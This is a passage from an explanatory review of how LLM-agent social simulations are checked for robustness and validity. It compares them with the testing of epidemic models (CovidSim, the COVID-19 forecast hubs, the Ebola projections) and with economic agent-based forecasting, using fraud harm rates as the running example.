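In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed details that a researcher might consider trivial. (They are not the team that built Chiron.) In their main test, two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do well if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise the payoff, and only the format varied.

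GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their personas were written as bulleted lists than when they were written as paragraphs. The largest difference between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing DeepSeek-V3.2 alone would have missed the effect of format.

Ye and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, in which small changes grow through repeated interaction. However, another of their results suggests that small changes can have large effects without interaction. When GPT-5.2 played against a program that always cooperated, whatever the agents did, agents whose persona was written as a table earned 2 points more per round than agents whose persona was written as a paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and betraying it earns 5, so changing only the format turned agents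 that always cooperated into agents that always betrayed.

In their other simulation, a population of 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a social network. Doubling the number of posts each agent saw from 5 to 10 raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54% to 57%. Changing how much the agents remembered or how often they were active had no detectable effect.

Bin Tareaf's results are similarly uneven. Presenting the same information differently had a detectable effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but in one of those, swapping the order of two options lowered cooperation by 58 points. Rewording can also determine whether a simulation reproduces human effects at all. GLM-5.3's simulation score on REFLEX ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases of a single instruction.

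Testing one change at a time may miss effects that depend on other settings. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated social network 595 times with different combinations of seven settings. The choice of model mattered most, and the effects of some settings depended on the model or the number of agents. A setting that is harmless in a small test could therefore matter in the full simulation.

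### Matching the checks to the claim

Ye and colleagues propose an audit that varies the simulation at three levels:

- At the agent level, researchers change the model, the personas, and how agents remember and reason.
- At the interaction level, they change who meets whom, what agents can see and do, and how any intervention reaches them.
- At the system level, they change the network and the size and make-up of the population.

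Other checks change only the design's presentation, for example by reordering the instructions or replacing words with synonyms.

Stronger claims need more of these checks. A researcher who uses a simulation to suggest an idea should at least show that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one random starting point or one model. Claims about why something happens need tests across personas, memory, interaction and environment. Claims about policies or interventions need the most checks, especially if a mistake could hurt people. A harm rate that a bank uses to decide how much money to set aside for victims would fall in this last group.

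Researchers also have to say in advance which changes to a simulation should affect its results. In Ren and colleagues' fraud benchmark, the share of users defrauded should depend on the number of fraudsters, but not on whether the personas are written as lists or paragraphs. A result that holds only for one fraudster per ten users is therefore still valid for platforms with that ratio. If the result changes with the persona format, Ye and colleagues would call it "implementation-sensitive", and it can't support a general claim about fraud.

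They acknowledge that every scientific method is sensitive to some choices, but argue that other fields have standard ways to test for this and LLM simulation doesn't. They also acknowledge that a full audit would be expensive, but say researchers can focus on the choices most likely to affect their claim and list the ones they didn't test.

A more serious limitation is that a stable result can be wrong. In REFLEX's experiment on ratings, people were more likely to upvote a comment that already had an upvote. In the simulated example, all 12 readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score, and repeated runs gave the same result. The simulation would look robust despite missing the effect entirely. Ye and colleagues accept that a simulation also needs to resemble reality, so an audit can rule out a harm rate but can't confirm one.

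### What researchers check in practice

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which LLM agents interacted to reproduce human social behaviour. Twelve studies used human data, such as social media records or behavioural experiments, as a main check on the simulation, and four more used such data as a secondary check. Subjective judgements were the main check in 22 studies and the only check in 15. In some of these, researchers or paid raters judged whether the agents seemed believable, and in others a language model did.

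Comparisons with human data can also test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a scam spreads, knowing that the agents' posts read like real ones doesn't help much. Larooij and Törnberg say the data should concern the behaviour under study, such as how often people share a message after seeing it.

Most of the studies relied on a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that, at June 2025 prices, a simple run of 100 agents costs $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs. They put the total for GPT-4.1 at half a million dollars, but their per-run figure gives $100,000. With the cheap model, the total would be $5,000, which many research groups could afford.

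Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, also found problems in the design of such studies. Only three of the 34 studies they could assess met all six of their criteria, which include diverse agents, genuine interaction and prompts that don't dictate the result. One study of false news, for example, had told its agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. When Zhou and colleagues repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

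Even a well-designed simulator can produce unrealistic interactions. OASIS, the simulator that Ren and colleagues' fraud benchmark runs on, was one of the three that met every criterion, but Larooij and Törnberg note that its agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more than people do. The readers in the REFLEX example ignored early votes entirely. Simulated people can therefore be influenced too easily or not at all, and no standard correction would fix both.

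*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, warns that people may start using untested simulators for high-stakes decisions. It argues that researchers should expand the field more slowly and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable tests. These would especially help with estimating harm rates, because two teams that simulate the same scam currently have no common human result to compare theirs with.

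### The case for exploring

Simulations may still be useful for finding out how a harm could arise. Anthis and colleagues recommend them for pilot studies and think they can already help build new theories. In the network example, the spread stopped because a few agents between groups didn't adopt. This suggests that warning people who connect different communities might contain a scam better than warning the same number of people chosen at random. Researchers could test this on real people with a harmless message, and the test would be worth doing even if every percentage in the simulation were wrong.

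Larooij and Törnberg also think early-stage theorising may be the best use of these simulations, but they point out that a simulation may show that something happens without explaining why. Schelling's model of segregation is useful because it is so simple that anyone can trace how its rules produce the result, and nobody can trace a language model's choices in that way.

Exploration can also suggest the wrong mechanism. In human experiments on shared funds, people contribute more when they can pay to punish those who contribute little. The agents in REFLEX did the same in 90% of runs. But in Bin Tareaf's version, punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. A researcher who used only one of those four would have formed a plausible but false theory. Trying several models would have revealed the disagreement with little extra effort.

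Another position paper, *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, distinguishes predicting what people will do from replacing them in a study. Predictions only have to match what happens, but a simulation that replaces human participants also has to capture the process that produces their behaviour, and researchers must state and test the assumptions that link the simulation to that process. A simulator that repeatedly predicted fraud rates before anyone measured them could therefore be useful for forecasting, even if its agents fell for scams for different reasons than people do.

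## How epidemic models have been tested

Epidemiologists used agent-based models to advise governments long before anyone added language models to them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could compare hundreds of thousands of predictions from epidemic models with what happened soon afterwards, a far more thorough test than anyone has given a simulated fraud rate.

### From contact diaries to scored forecasts

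Researchers usually start an epidemic agent-based model by building a population from census data. They work out who meets whom from contact surveys, in which people list everyone they met in a day. They then fit the model by adjusting unknown inputs, such as the chance that a contact passes on the disease, until the simulated cases or deaths resemble the recorded ones. Next, they vary the inputs to see how much the results change, which is called sensitivity analysis. Finally, they publish forecasts and score them against data recorded later.

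Different models can fit the same data, so a good fit isn't enough to validate a model. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found that several scenarios produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different numbers of infected and immune people. For example, 1,000 deaths could come from 100,000 infections with a 1% fatality rate or from 200,000 with a rate of 0.5%. Both explanations fit the death count equally well, but they imply different numbers of people who can still be infected.

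Sensitivity analysis matters most when nobody has measured the inputs. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how researchers at Cornell University planned for autumn 2020 without accurate measurements of how the virus behaved among students. They ran their model with 2,000 combinations of plausible values, which showed how much the predicted number of infections depended on each unknown.

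### CovidSim's predictions

The most famous model of the COVID-19 pandemic was CovidSim, an agent-based model that a team at Imperial College London adapted from one for influenza planning. *Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes how the team built households from census information and took the disease parameters from data collected in Wuhan.

The team published its best-known results on 16 March 2020 in Imperial College London's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. The report predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States in an epidemic without any control measures. It also predicted deaths under mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, and under suppression. Suppression would combine case isolation, home quarantine, social distancing and the closure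 of schools and universities, and would switch the distancing and closures on and off according to the number of new intensive-care cases.

| Scenario for Great Britain | Predicted deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures | 410,000 to 550,000 |
| Mitigation | About 250,000 |
| Suppression with all four measures | 5,600 to 48,000 |

The ranges are from *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* quotes the figure for mitigation. Even the best mitigation policy would have needed eight times the available critical care surge capacity.

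The table contains three conditional predictions, and at most one of the conditions could come true. Britain introduced strict measures, so nobody can test the prediction of 510,000 deaths against the actual count.

The estimated number of deaths also depended heavily on the details of a policy. If each infected person initially infected 2.6 others, the model estimated 12,000 deaths when all four suppression measures began at 60 new intensive-care cases a week, and 48,000 when they began at 400. However, Imperial College London found that the relative effectiveness of different policies hardly depended on the local trigger, the infectiousness of the virus or the fatality rate. The model's ranking of policies was therefore much more stable than its estimates of deaths, though the ranking could still be wrong if the model misrepresented how people would respond to a policy.

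### Whether the code reproduced

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reproduced the main results of Report 9 with a rewritten public version of CovidSim. The University of Cambridge says he did not review the epidemiology. Software engineers called CovidSim's code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020).

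Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) also tested the original program, which was not public, in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*. They reproduced the published results exactly, but only in a particular cloud-computing environment. They could not do so on a Linux machine.

Reproducing a result confirms that the program produces the published number, but not that the number is right. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) raises a separate concern about reusing a model. Anyone who adapts an influenza model to a new disease needs to justify its suitability, including whether the old parameter values still apply.

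### What happened when the inputs varied

CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Many of them, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the simulations of early 2020. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues varied 60 parameters and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a range of plausible values and ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

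For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The current version of the model predicts 9,500 with its standard settings, and the average across the new runs was almost double that. A few runs predicted more than 40,000 deaths, five to six times the figure in Report 9. Their inputs were as reasonable as the original ones, so a minister who saw only the single figure would not have known how widely the model's predictions could vary.

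To measure how much the model amplified uncertainty, Edeling and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its average. This ratio averaged about 0.20 for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so the model amplified the uncertainty by factors of about 3 and 2, respectively.

Some amplification is normal in a model that multiplies uncertain quantities. The earlier formula for scams, for instance, approximates the harm rate as the product of three inputs. If each input had a ratio of 0.20 and their errors were independent, the ratio for the harm rate would be about 0.35. A factor of 3 therefore doesn't prove that CovidSim was badly built, but it does mean that a single prediction from the model is of little use without a range.

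Three parameters accounted for roughly half the variance in predicted deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the delay before case isolation began, the amount of contact that remained under social distancing, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first two depend on how people and institutions respond, and Edeling and colleagues found that intervention parameters were the most influential overall. LLM agents could in principle improve how epidemic models represent these responses, but their mistakes would also matter most here.

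Neither scenario's range of predictions included the number of deaths that Britain recorded. One reason is that the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Edeling and colleagues also point out that the Imperial team had never claimed its settings would match the deaths of the following months. The test still shows that sensitivity analysis can produce a wide range that misses the actual outcome, because varying the inputs can't reveal errors in the model's structure or in the scenario.

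### What a 95% interval should contain

Forecasters can express their uncertainty as an interval, for example "between 200 and 500 deaths next week, with 95% probability". Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the actual outcome. If a model's 95% intervals are accurate, their coverage should be about 95% over many forecasts. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident.

Coverage alone would reward vague forecasts, since an interval from zero to a million deaths is almost always right. Researchers therefore also use scores that penalise width. For a single 95% interval,

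score = width of the interval + 40 × distance by which the outcome misses it

and a lower score is better. Suppose a simulation predicts that 2% to 6% of people will lose money to fraud. If the true rate is 5%, the score is 4. If the true rate is 7%, the score is 44, which is worse than the 20 that a forecast of "0% to 20%" would earn. The weighted interval score, which both of the following evaluations use, combines such scores for several intervals.

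Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of deaths in the 50 states over 79 weeks. The models came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams every week. For half of the models, the 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time, and for three models, less than 35% of the time.

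One of the 28 models was a simple baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's. Nine of the other 27 did no better, even though most of them used more data.

Accuracy also fell the further ahead the teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had roughly three to four times as much error at 20 weeks as at one week.

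The best overall model was an ensemble that combined the forecasts of all the eligible teams. It had 39% less error than the baseline, and its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. It was rarely the most accurate model for a given week and state, but it was seldom among the worst. Combining models can't remove errors they share, though. Most models, and the ensemble too, predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

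A researcher could similarly combine fraud simulations that use different language models. This would avoid relying on the worst model alone, but if all the models were more cautious than people, the combined fraud rate would still be too low.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast predicts what will happen, while a scenario projection predicts what would happen under stated conditions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected scenario projections, usually for several months ahead. Most rounds had four scenarios that combined two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

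*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) evaluated the scenarios separately from the models. Unexpected variants invalidated the scenarios' assumptions in 7 of the 14 published rounds. On average, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks. To judge the models, the researchers used only the weeks and scenarios in which the assumptions had roughly come true.

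| Outcome | Coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals | Median coverage of individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The typical model was therefore badly overconfident. The ensemble did better partly because the hub pooled the models' probabilities instead of averaging the ends of their intervals. If one model predicts a rate of 1% to 3% and another predicts 7% to 9%, averaging the ends gives 4% to 6%, a range to which both models give a low probability. Pooling gives roughly 1% to 9%, which is wide enough to cover both predictions.

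CovidSim is agent-based, but the hubs collected many kinds of model. The top performers in Cramer and colleagues' study included models that represent how infection spreads and others that mostly extrapolate trends. Cramer and colleagues do not report separate results for agent-based models, and Howerton and colleagues' medians combine all the participating teams. The coverage figures are therefore evidence about epidemic modelling in general and can't show whether simulating individuals makes predictions better or worse.

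### The Ebola projection

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published projections from EbolaResponse, a model that was not agent-based. The model projected that, without further interventions or changes in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for underreporting. According to CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), 22,092 cases had been reported by 25 January. The projection of 550,000 was about 25 times that count, even though the count also included Guinea.

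The projection applied only if nothing changed. A great deal did change, so it would have been badly wrong as a forecast. *Understanding Ebola* cites a United Nations estimate that each case led to about 1.4 others in September and fewer than one by December. After eight rounds of infection, an average of 1.4 multiplies the number of new cases by nearly 15, while an average of 0.9 cuts it by more than half. A moderate change in behaviour or medical care can therefore greatly change the total, as in the earlier example of a scam that can only just spread.

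*Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* fitted an agent-based model to official case counts and estimated that the density of the simulated contact networks fell by about 19% between the early months and the end of the year. Its other estimates are harder to accept. It put the number of people infected by each case in Liberia above 2.3 until mid-October, which implies that cases were still rising, but CDC's *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014) places the peak of Liberia's weekly cases in mid-September.

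The timing of that peak also complicates the defence of the CDC projection. Liberia's cases stopped rising at about the time CDC published it, so its assumption of no change may already have been out of date. The change was hard to see at the time. *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*, which used counts up to 25 October, still described intense growth in Liberia. In November, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014) reported in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that models gave conflicting results about whether the country's epidemic was slowing.

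The low count therefore neither refutes nor supports the model. A fair test would put the actual changes in treatment and behaviour into the model and compare the new result with the count. Without that test, anyone could excuse any overestimate by saying that people had responded to the warning. A researcher who predicted a wave of scam losses that never came could make the same excuse, especially if banks had tightened their checks after reading the prediction.

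### Language models inside epidemic models

Behaviour is hard to include in an epidemic model because people react to the epidemic itself. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) reports that a fairly small behavioural response delayed the peak in a model by up to 50%. Some researchers now use language models to predict such responses.

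In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on real hospital data. They started with pre-pandemic diaries in which French people had listed their contacts. For each week, they gave a language model a diary, the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and had it select which contacts that person would keep. They converted these selections into contact rates between age groups for a compartmental model, which tracks the number of people in categories such as infected and recovered. The simulation was therefore not agent-based.

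Before the pandemic, people had an average of 12.67 contacts a day. In simulations of France's first lockdown using the three language models, the average fell to between 3.15 and 3.74, close to the 3.44 that other researchers had estimated from data on people's movements. No survey had tracked contacts throughout the period, so Mao and colleagues could not check the simulated decisions directly.

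They then used GPT-4o mini to make the decisions and forecast hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead, starting from each of 13 consecutive weeks in autumn 2020. The average error score was 1,298, compared with 2,443 when the same epidemic model kept contact rates fixed at their latest movement-based values, and at least 3,047 for three statistical methods. For forecasts one week ahead, however, the best statistical method did as well as the model with GPT-4o mini.

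The 95% intervals contained the observed value in 96.2% of forecasts, compared with 71.2% to 82.7% for the other methods. There were 52 forecasts, four from each of 13 starting weeks, so 96.2% corresponds to 50 of them. These forecasts overlap and describe a single wave in one country, so they provide much less evidence than 52 independent tests would.

The largest errors came just before the second national lockdown, because the language model had no information about the coming restrictions. When Mao and colleagues supplied the policies France actually adopted, the average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead. The Ebola projection lacked this kind of test.

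Accounts of the French epidemic in its training data may have helped the language model. Mao and colleagues hid the dates and the name of the disease, and got similar results when they removed more clues or told the model which epidemic it was. This is reassuring, but the results would also be similar if the model had recognised the pandemic every time. The researchers accept that only a new epidemic could settle the question.

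Mao and colleagues also used hospital data to set the level of infection, so the language model only had to supply changes in behaviour. They multiplied the model's contact rates by a correction factor, which they refitted to hospital admissions every week up to the start of each forecast. In a longer reconstruction of the epidemic, the median factor ranged from 1.13 to 1.59 across the three language models.

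In the reconstruction, a nearly correct total also hid errors within age groups. When the researchers kept the pre-pandemic contact pattern and only rescaled it, the model's total admissions came within about 2% of the real number. But the model overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24.0% and underestimated those of older people by 10.2%. The researchers found these errors because they had fitted the model only to the total and kept the figures for each age group for testing. With GPT-4o mini's contact patterns, the overestimate fell to 10.2% and the underestimate to 2.9%. The movement-based contact rates also performed well, and no method was best for every age group.

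Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *The Epi-LLM Framework*, used LLM agents in an agent-based epidemic model. Each agent decided once a day whether to quarantine. Quarantining protected the agent but earned it fewer points. The researchers compared the agents with students at the American University of Iraq-Baghdad who had played a similar game on their phones, rather than with people in a real outbreak.

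Health beliefs predicted quarantine weakly, to about the same degree in agents and human players, and agents who considered the disease severe quarantined more. Strong health beliefs also changed how much the cost of quarantine mattered to the human players, but the agents did not reproduce this subtler pattern. Ferencz and colleagues ran each language model only once in their main comparison, and they say formal validation is the next step before treating the simulation as an accurate model of a particular population.

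Language models can also help build epidemic models without simulating the people in them. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) tests such a system on past rounds of the Scenario Modeling Hub and on COVID-19 surveillance data. These tests don't measure whether LLM agents behave like people.

### What fraud and chatbot research could borrow

Epidemiologists had two advantages that fraud researchers mostly lack. Health agencies counted deaths every week in every state, while fraud surveys usually run once a year at most, and their estimates can differ by a factor of forty. Epidemiologists could also measure much of the process that produces infections, including who meets whom and how long people take to become infectious. Fraud researchers have no comparable data on how many scam messages people receive or how a victim's loss affects the next person's risk.

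Short-term forecasts of epidemic deaths also benefit from the delay between infection and death, because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected. Most scams don't offer such an early signal. New variants upset many COVID-19 scenarios, but viruses don't change deliberately, as scammers can when a bank introduces a new warning.

More frequent but incomplete fraud data may exist. Banks know how many customers report scam payments each week, and agencies receive complaints continuously. These counts miss many victims, but researchers could still use them to score forecasts of the next month's reports. This would test predictions about reporting, which are narrower than predictions about harm. Chatbot companies could also score forecasts against their weekly counts of signs of distress.

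If a model's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 40% of the time, a handful of independent forecasts would usually reveal the problem, because the chance that five out of five intervals contain the outcome is about 1%. Milder overconfidence takes more forecasts to detect. If the intervals contain the outcome 79% of the time, the chance of ten out of ten is about 9%, compared with 60% for a perfectly calibrated model. With one national forecast a year, even ten years of results might not distinguish the two models. Researchers could collect evidence faster by forecasting many regions and types of scam at once, but these forecasts would not be fully independent.

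They could also immediately adopt the simple baseline, which forecasts no change from last year. For the 31% rise in fraud incidents in England and Wales mentioned earlier, that forecast would have been about 24% too low. A simulation with an error at least that large would be no improvement on last year's figure, however realistic its agents seemed.

Much of the software for such a comparison already exists. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared tools for collecting, combining and scoring forecasts from different teams. To start a similar hub for fraud, researchers would mainly need a bank or public agency that publishes consistent counts on a fixed schedule, and teams willing to submit simulated rates before each count comes out.

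## How economic agent-based models have been tested

Economists took longer than epidemiologists to test their agent-based models against later data. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) traces the first data-based model of a whole economy to Bergmann in 1974, whose model fitted US statistics for 1967 to 1970. Agent-based macroeconomics took off about 30 years later, but for a long time it had little connection to real-world data. Researchers mostly checked whether a model reproduced familiar patterns. They have only recently compared the models' forecasts with those of simpler methods.

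### Patterns that many models reproduce

A stylised fact is a statistical pattern that economists find repeatedly. For example, very large daily rises and falls in share prices are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution (fat-tailed returns), and most countries have a few huge firms and many tiny ones.

In *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance*, Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues (2017) describe four levels of validation, from a caricature of reality to a numerical match with data on individual people and firms. To be published, a model usually had to reach only the second level, qualitative agreement with large-scale patterns. Reproducing stylised facts is the easiest way to reach that level.

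Reproducing an observed pattern is a weak test of a model because very different processes can produce the same pattern. Fagiolo and colleagues cite the economist William Brock's argument that a stylised fact describes data without showing what caused them. A model with many adjustable parameters may also be able to match almost any pattern.

A simulation can also reproduce a pattern in harm while getting the rate of harm wrong. In Hydari and colleagues' phishing data, employees who clicked on one email were about 2.2 times as likely as others to click on the next. A simulation could match that ratio even if all its employees clicked three times as often as real ones.

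### Fitting a model with simulated moments

Economists can set a stricter test by estimating a model's parameters from data. One common method is the method of simulated moments, where a "moment" is a summary statistic such as an average or a variance. For a fraud simulation, it would work like this:

1. Choose some statistics from real data, such as the share of people who lose money in a year and the share who lose money more than once.
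2. Pick starting values for the unknown parameters, such as the number of scam messages per person and the chance that a message leads to a loss.
3. Run the simulation many times and calculate the average of each statistic.
4. Measure the distance between the simulated and real statistics.
5. Change the parameters and repeat until the distance stops shrinking.

A common measure of distance is

D(θ) = Σ wₖ × (simulated statistic k − real statistic k)²

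where θ is the set of parameter values and wₖ is the weight given to statistic k.

Fagiolo and colleagues point out three drawbacks. There is usually no formula for the best parameters, so researchers have to search for them numerically. The search takes many runs of the model. The choice of statistics is also arbitrary, and it can change the answer.

They report a test by Lamperti in which the choice of criterion made a large difference. Lamperti treated each of nine simple time-series models in turn as the real world and checked how often different criteria identified the right model. Comparing averages identified it 44% of the time, and comparing variances 22%. A measure that compared patterns of change over time identified it 88% of the time.

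The method is harder to use with LLM agents, partly because running them so many times is expensive. Researchers can also adjust a rule-based agent's numbers in small steps, whereas small changes to an LLM agent's prompt can have unpredictable effects.

### When several settings fit equally well

As in epidemic modelling, the search may find several sets of parameters that match the data about equally well. In the invented example below, each message has the same independent chance of causing a loss.

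| Messages per person a year | Chance of loss per message | Yearly harm rate | Share who lose money more than once | Harm rate if messages halve | Harm rate with ten extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 0.07% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 0.07% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 40 | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.08% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

Adding the share of repeat victims as a second statistic hardly helps to tell the three cases apart. In a survey of 51,200 people, the size of the BJS fraud survey, about 36 people would be repeat victims in the first case and 39 in the last, a difference that chance could easily hide. A count of the scam messages people receive would separate the three cases immediately.

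Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the question. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) reports a referee's suggestion that a model is good enough for a policy question if every version that fits the data gives the same answer. In the fraud simulation, those versions agree on what happens when a filter stops half of all scam messages, but they differ on what happens when a new gang sends everyone ten more. For the second question, a researcher should report the whole range from 4.9% to 7.7% instead of choosing one set of parameters.

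### Forecasting the Austrian economy

The best-known forecasting test is in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, where Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria at full scale, with one agent for each of its roughly 8.8 million people and further agents for its firms and public bodies. The agents follow simple rules for producing, spending, hiring and lending. Most parameters come directly from census data, business records and national accounts, so few could be tuned to improve the model's fit.

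The researchers started the model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019 and forecast up to 12 quarters ahead, averaging 500 runs each time. They compared its errors with those of four other methods:

- An autoregression predicts each variable from its own previous value.
- A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several variables together from all their previous values.
- A vector error correction model (VECM) also uses long-run relationships between the variables.
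- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the standard type at central banks, assumes that households and firms plan ahead optimally.

The table shows the typical error for GDP as an approximate percentage of GDP. The last three rows are calculated from the relative errors that Poledna and colleagues published.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
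| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

At 12 quarters, the agent-based model's error was 49% smaller than the VAR's but 3% larger than that of the autoregression, a far simpler method. How accurate the model looks therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Poledna and colleagues conclude that the model can compete with standard ones, which is fair, although the VECM was more accurate for GDP at all three of these horizons.

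Results for the other variables were similar. The agent-based model's errors were within 2% of the autoregression's for inflation, within 4% for interest rates, and 4% to 7% larger for investment. For household consumption, they were 16% larger one quarter ahead and 20% smaller 12 quarters ahead. Almost none of these differences were statistically significant. Even the 49% improvement over the VAR could easily be due to chance, because ten years contain only about three separate 12-quarter periods.

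Some industries also had large errors that did not show up in the total. For real estate, the agent-based model's error was 39% larger than a VAR's when forecasting one quarter ahead and 271% larger when forecasting 12 quarters ahead.

Two features of the test made forecasting easier than estimating a harm rate from scratch. Each forecast started from Austria's actual GDP in the starting quarter, so the model only had to predict the change, whereas in Ren and colleagues' fraud benchmark the simulation has to produce the whole level of fraud. Poledna and colleagues also used revised data, some of which statisticians publish years later, so nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time.

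### Later forecasts and central banks

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended this kind of test to 38 countries. In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model forecast consumption well, but neither it nor the earlier model forecast investment well.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses a much simpler model, with about 2,000 simulated workers and nearly all its data taken from a single table of what each industry buys from the others. Over nine years, its forecasts of Austria's annual growth were off by an average of 1.22 percentage points, close to the 1.3 points that Jaraiz cites for the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for advanced economies.

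The error was only 0.42 points in five years without a crisis, but this figure is less convincing because a forecaster can't know in advance which years will be free of surprises. The model passed a classic stylised-fact test by producing firm-size distributions that matched European data, yet it overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points in Germany and 2.8 in France.

Central banks use agent-based models too. A European Central Bank workshop programme (2025) lists a talk by researchers at Hungary's central bank on applications of their detailed model of the country's housing market. In their survey *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks*, Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2026) call these models "effective complementary tools" but see substantial room for improvement. This use shows that central bank economists find the models helpful alongside other methods, which is weaker evidence than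 a record of accurate forecasts.

### A forecast published before the outcome

In May 2020, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues published a forecast of how far the first COVID-19 lockdown would reduce the UK's output. They predicted that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate in August was a fall of 22.1% (*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model*, 2022).

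The Bank of England had forecast a fall of roughly 30%. The median forecast from other institutions was a fall of 16.6% from the first quarter, when GDP had already dropped by about 2%. That is equivalent to a fall of about 18% from the end of 2019.

The model represents each of 55 industries as one firm and all households as one household, so it is not strictly agent-based. Like an agent-based model, though, it follows simple rules day by day, and shortages can spread from one industry to another. The researchers asked industry analysts which supplies each industry couldn't do without. Steelmakers, for example, buy from restaurants but can make steel without them. A standard model that treats every supply as essential would have shown steel production falling when the restaurants closed.

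The accurate total was partly luck. The average error for individual industries was about 13.5 percentage points, so overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out to a large extent. In an earlier version of the paper, *In and out of lockdown*, Pichler and colleagues (2021) found that several combinations of assumptions gave good results. Assuming larger initial shocks could offset assuming that industries coped more easily with missing supplies. The total also came from a single forecast, published when the quarter was more than half over.

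Even so, it is better evidence than a good fit to past data, because the researchers couldn't adjust the model to an outcome that nobody knew yet. It also shows that a simulation can be useful when conditions change sharply, since a forecast of no change would have been wrong by 22 percentage points. Hommes and Poledna similarly argue in *Forecasting economic crises* that agent-based models should have an advantage in crises, because standard equilibrium models usually leave out the feedback that makes a crisis grow.

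### Economies of LLM agents

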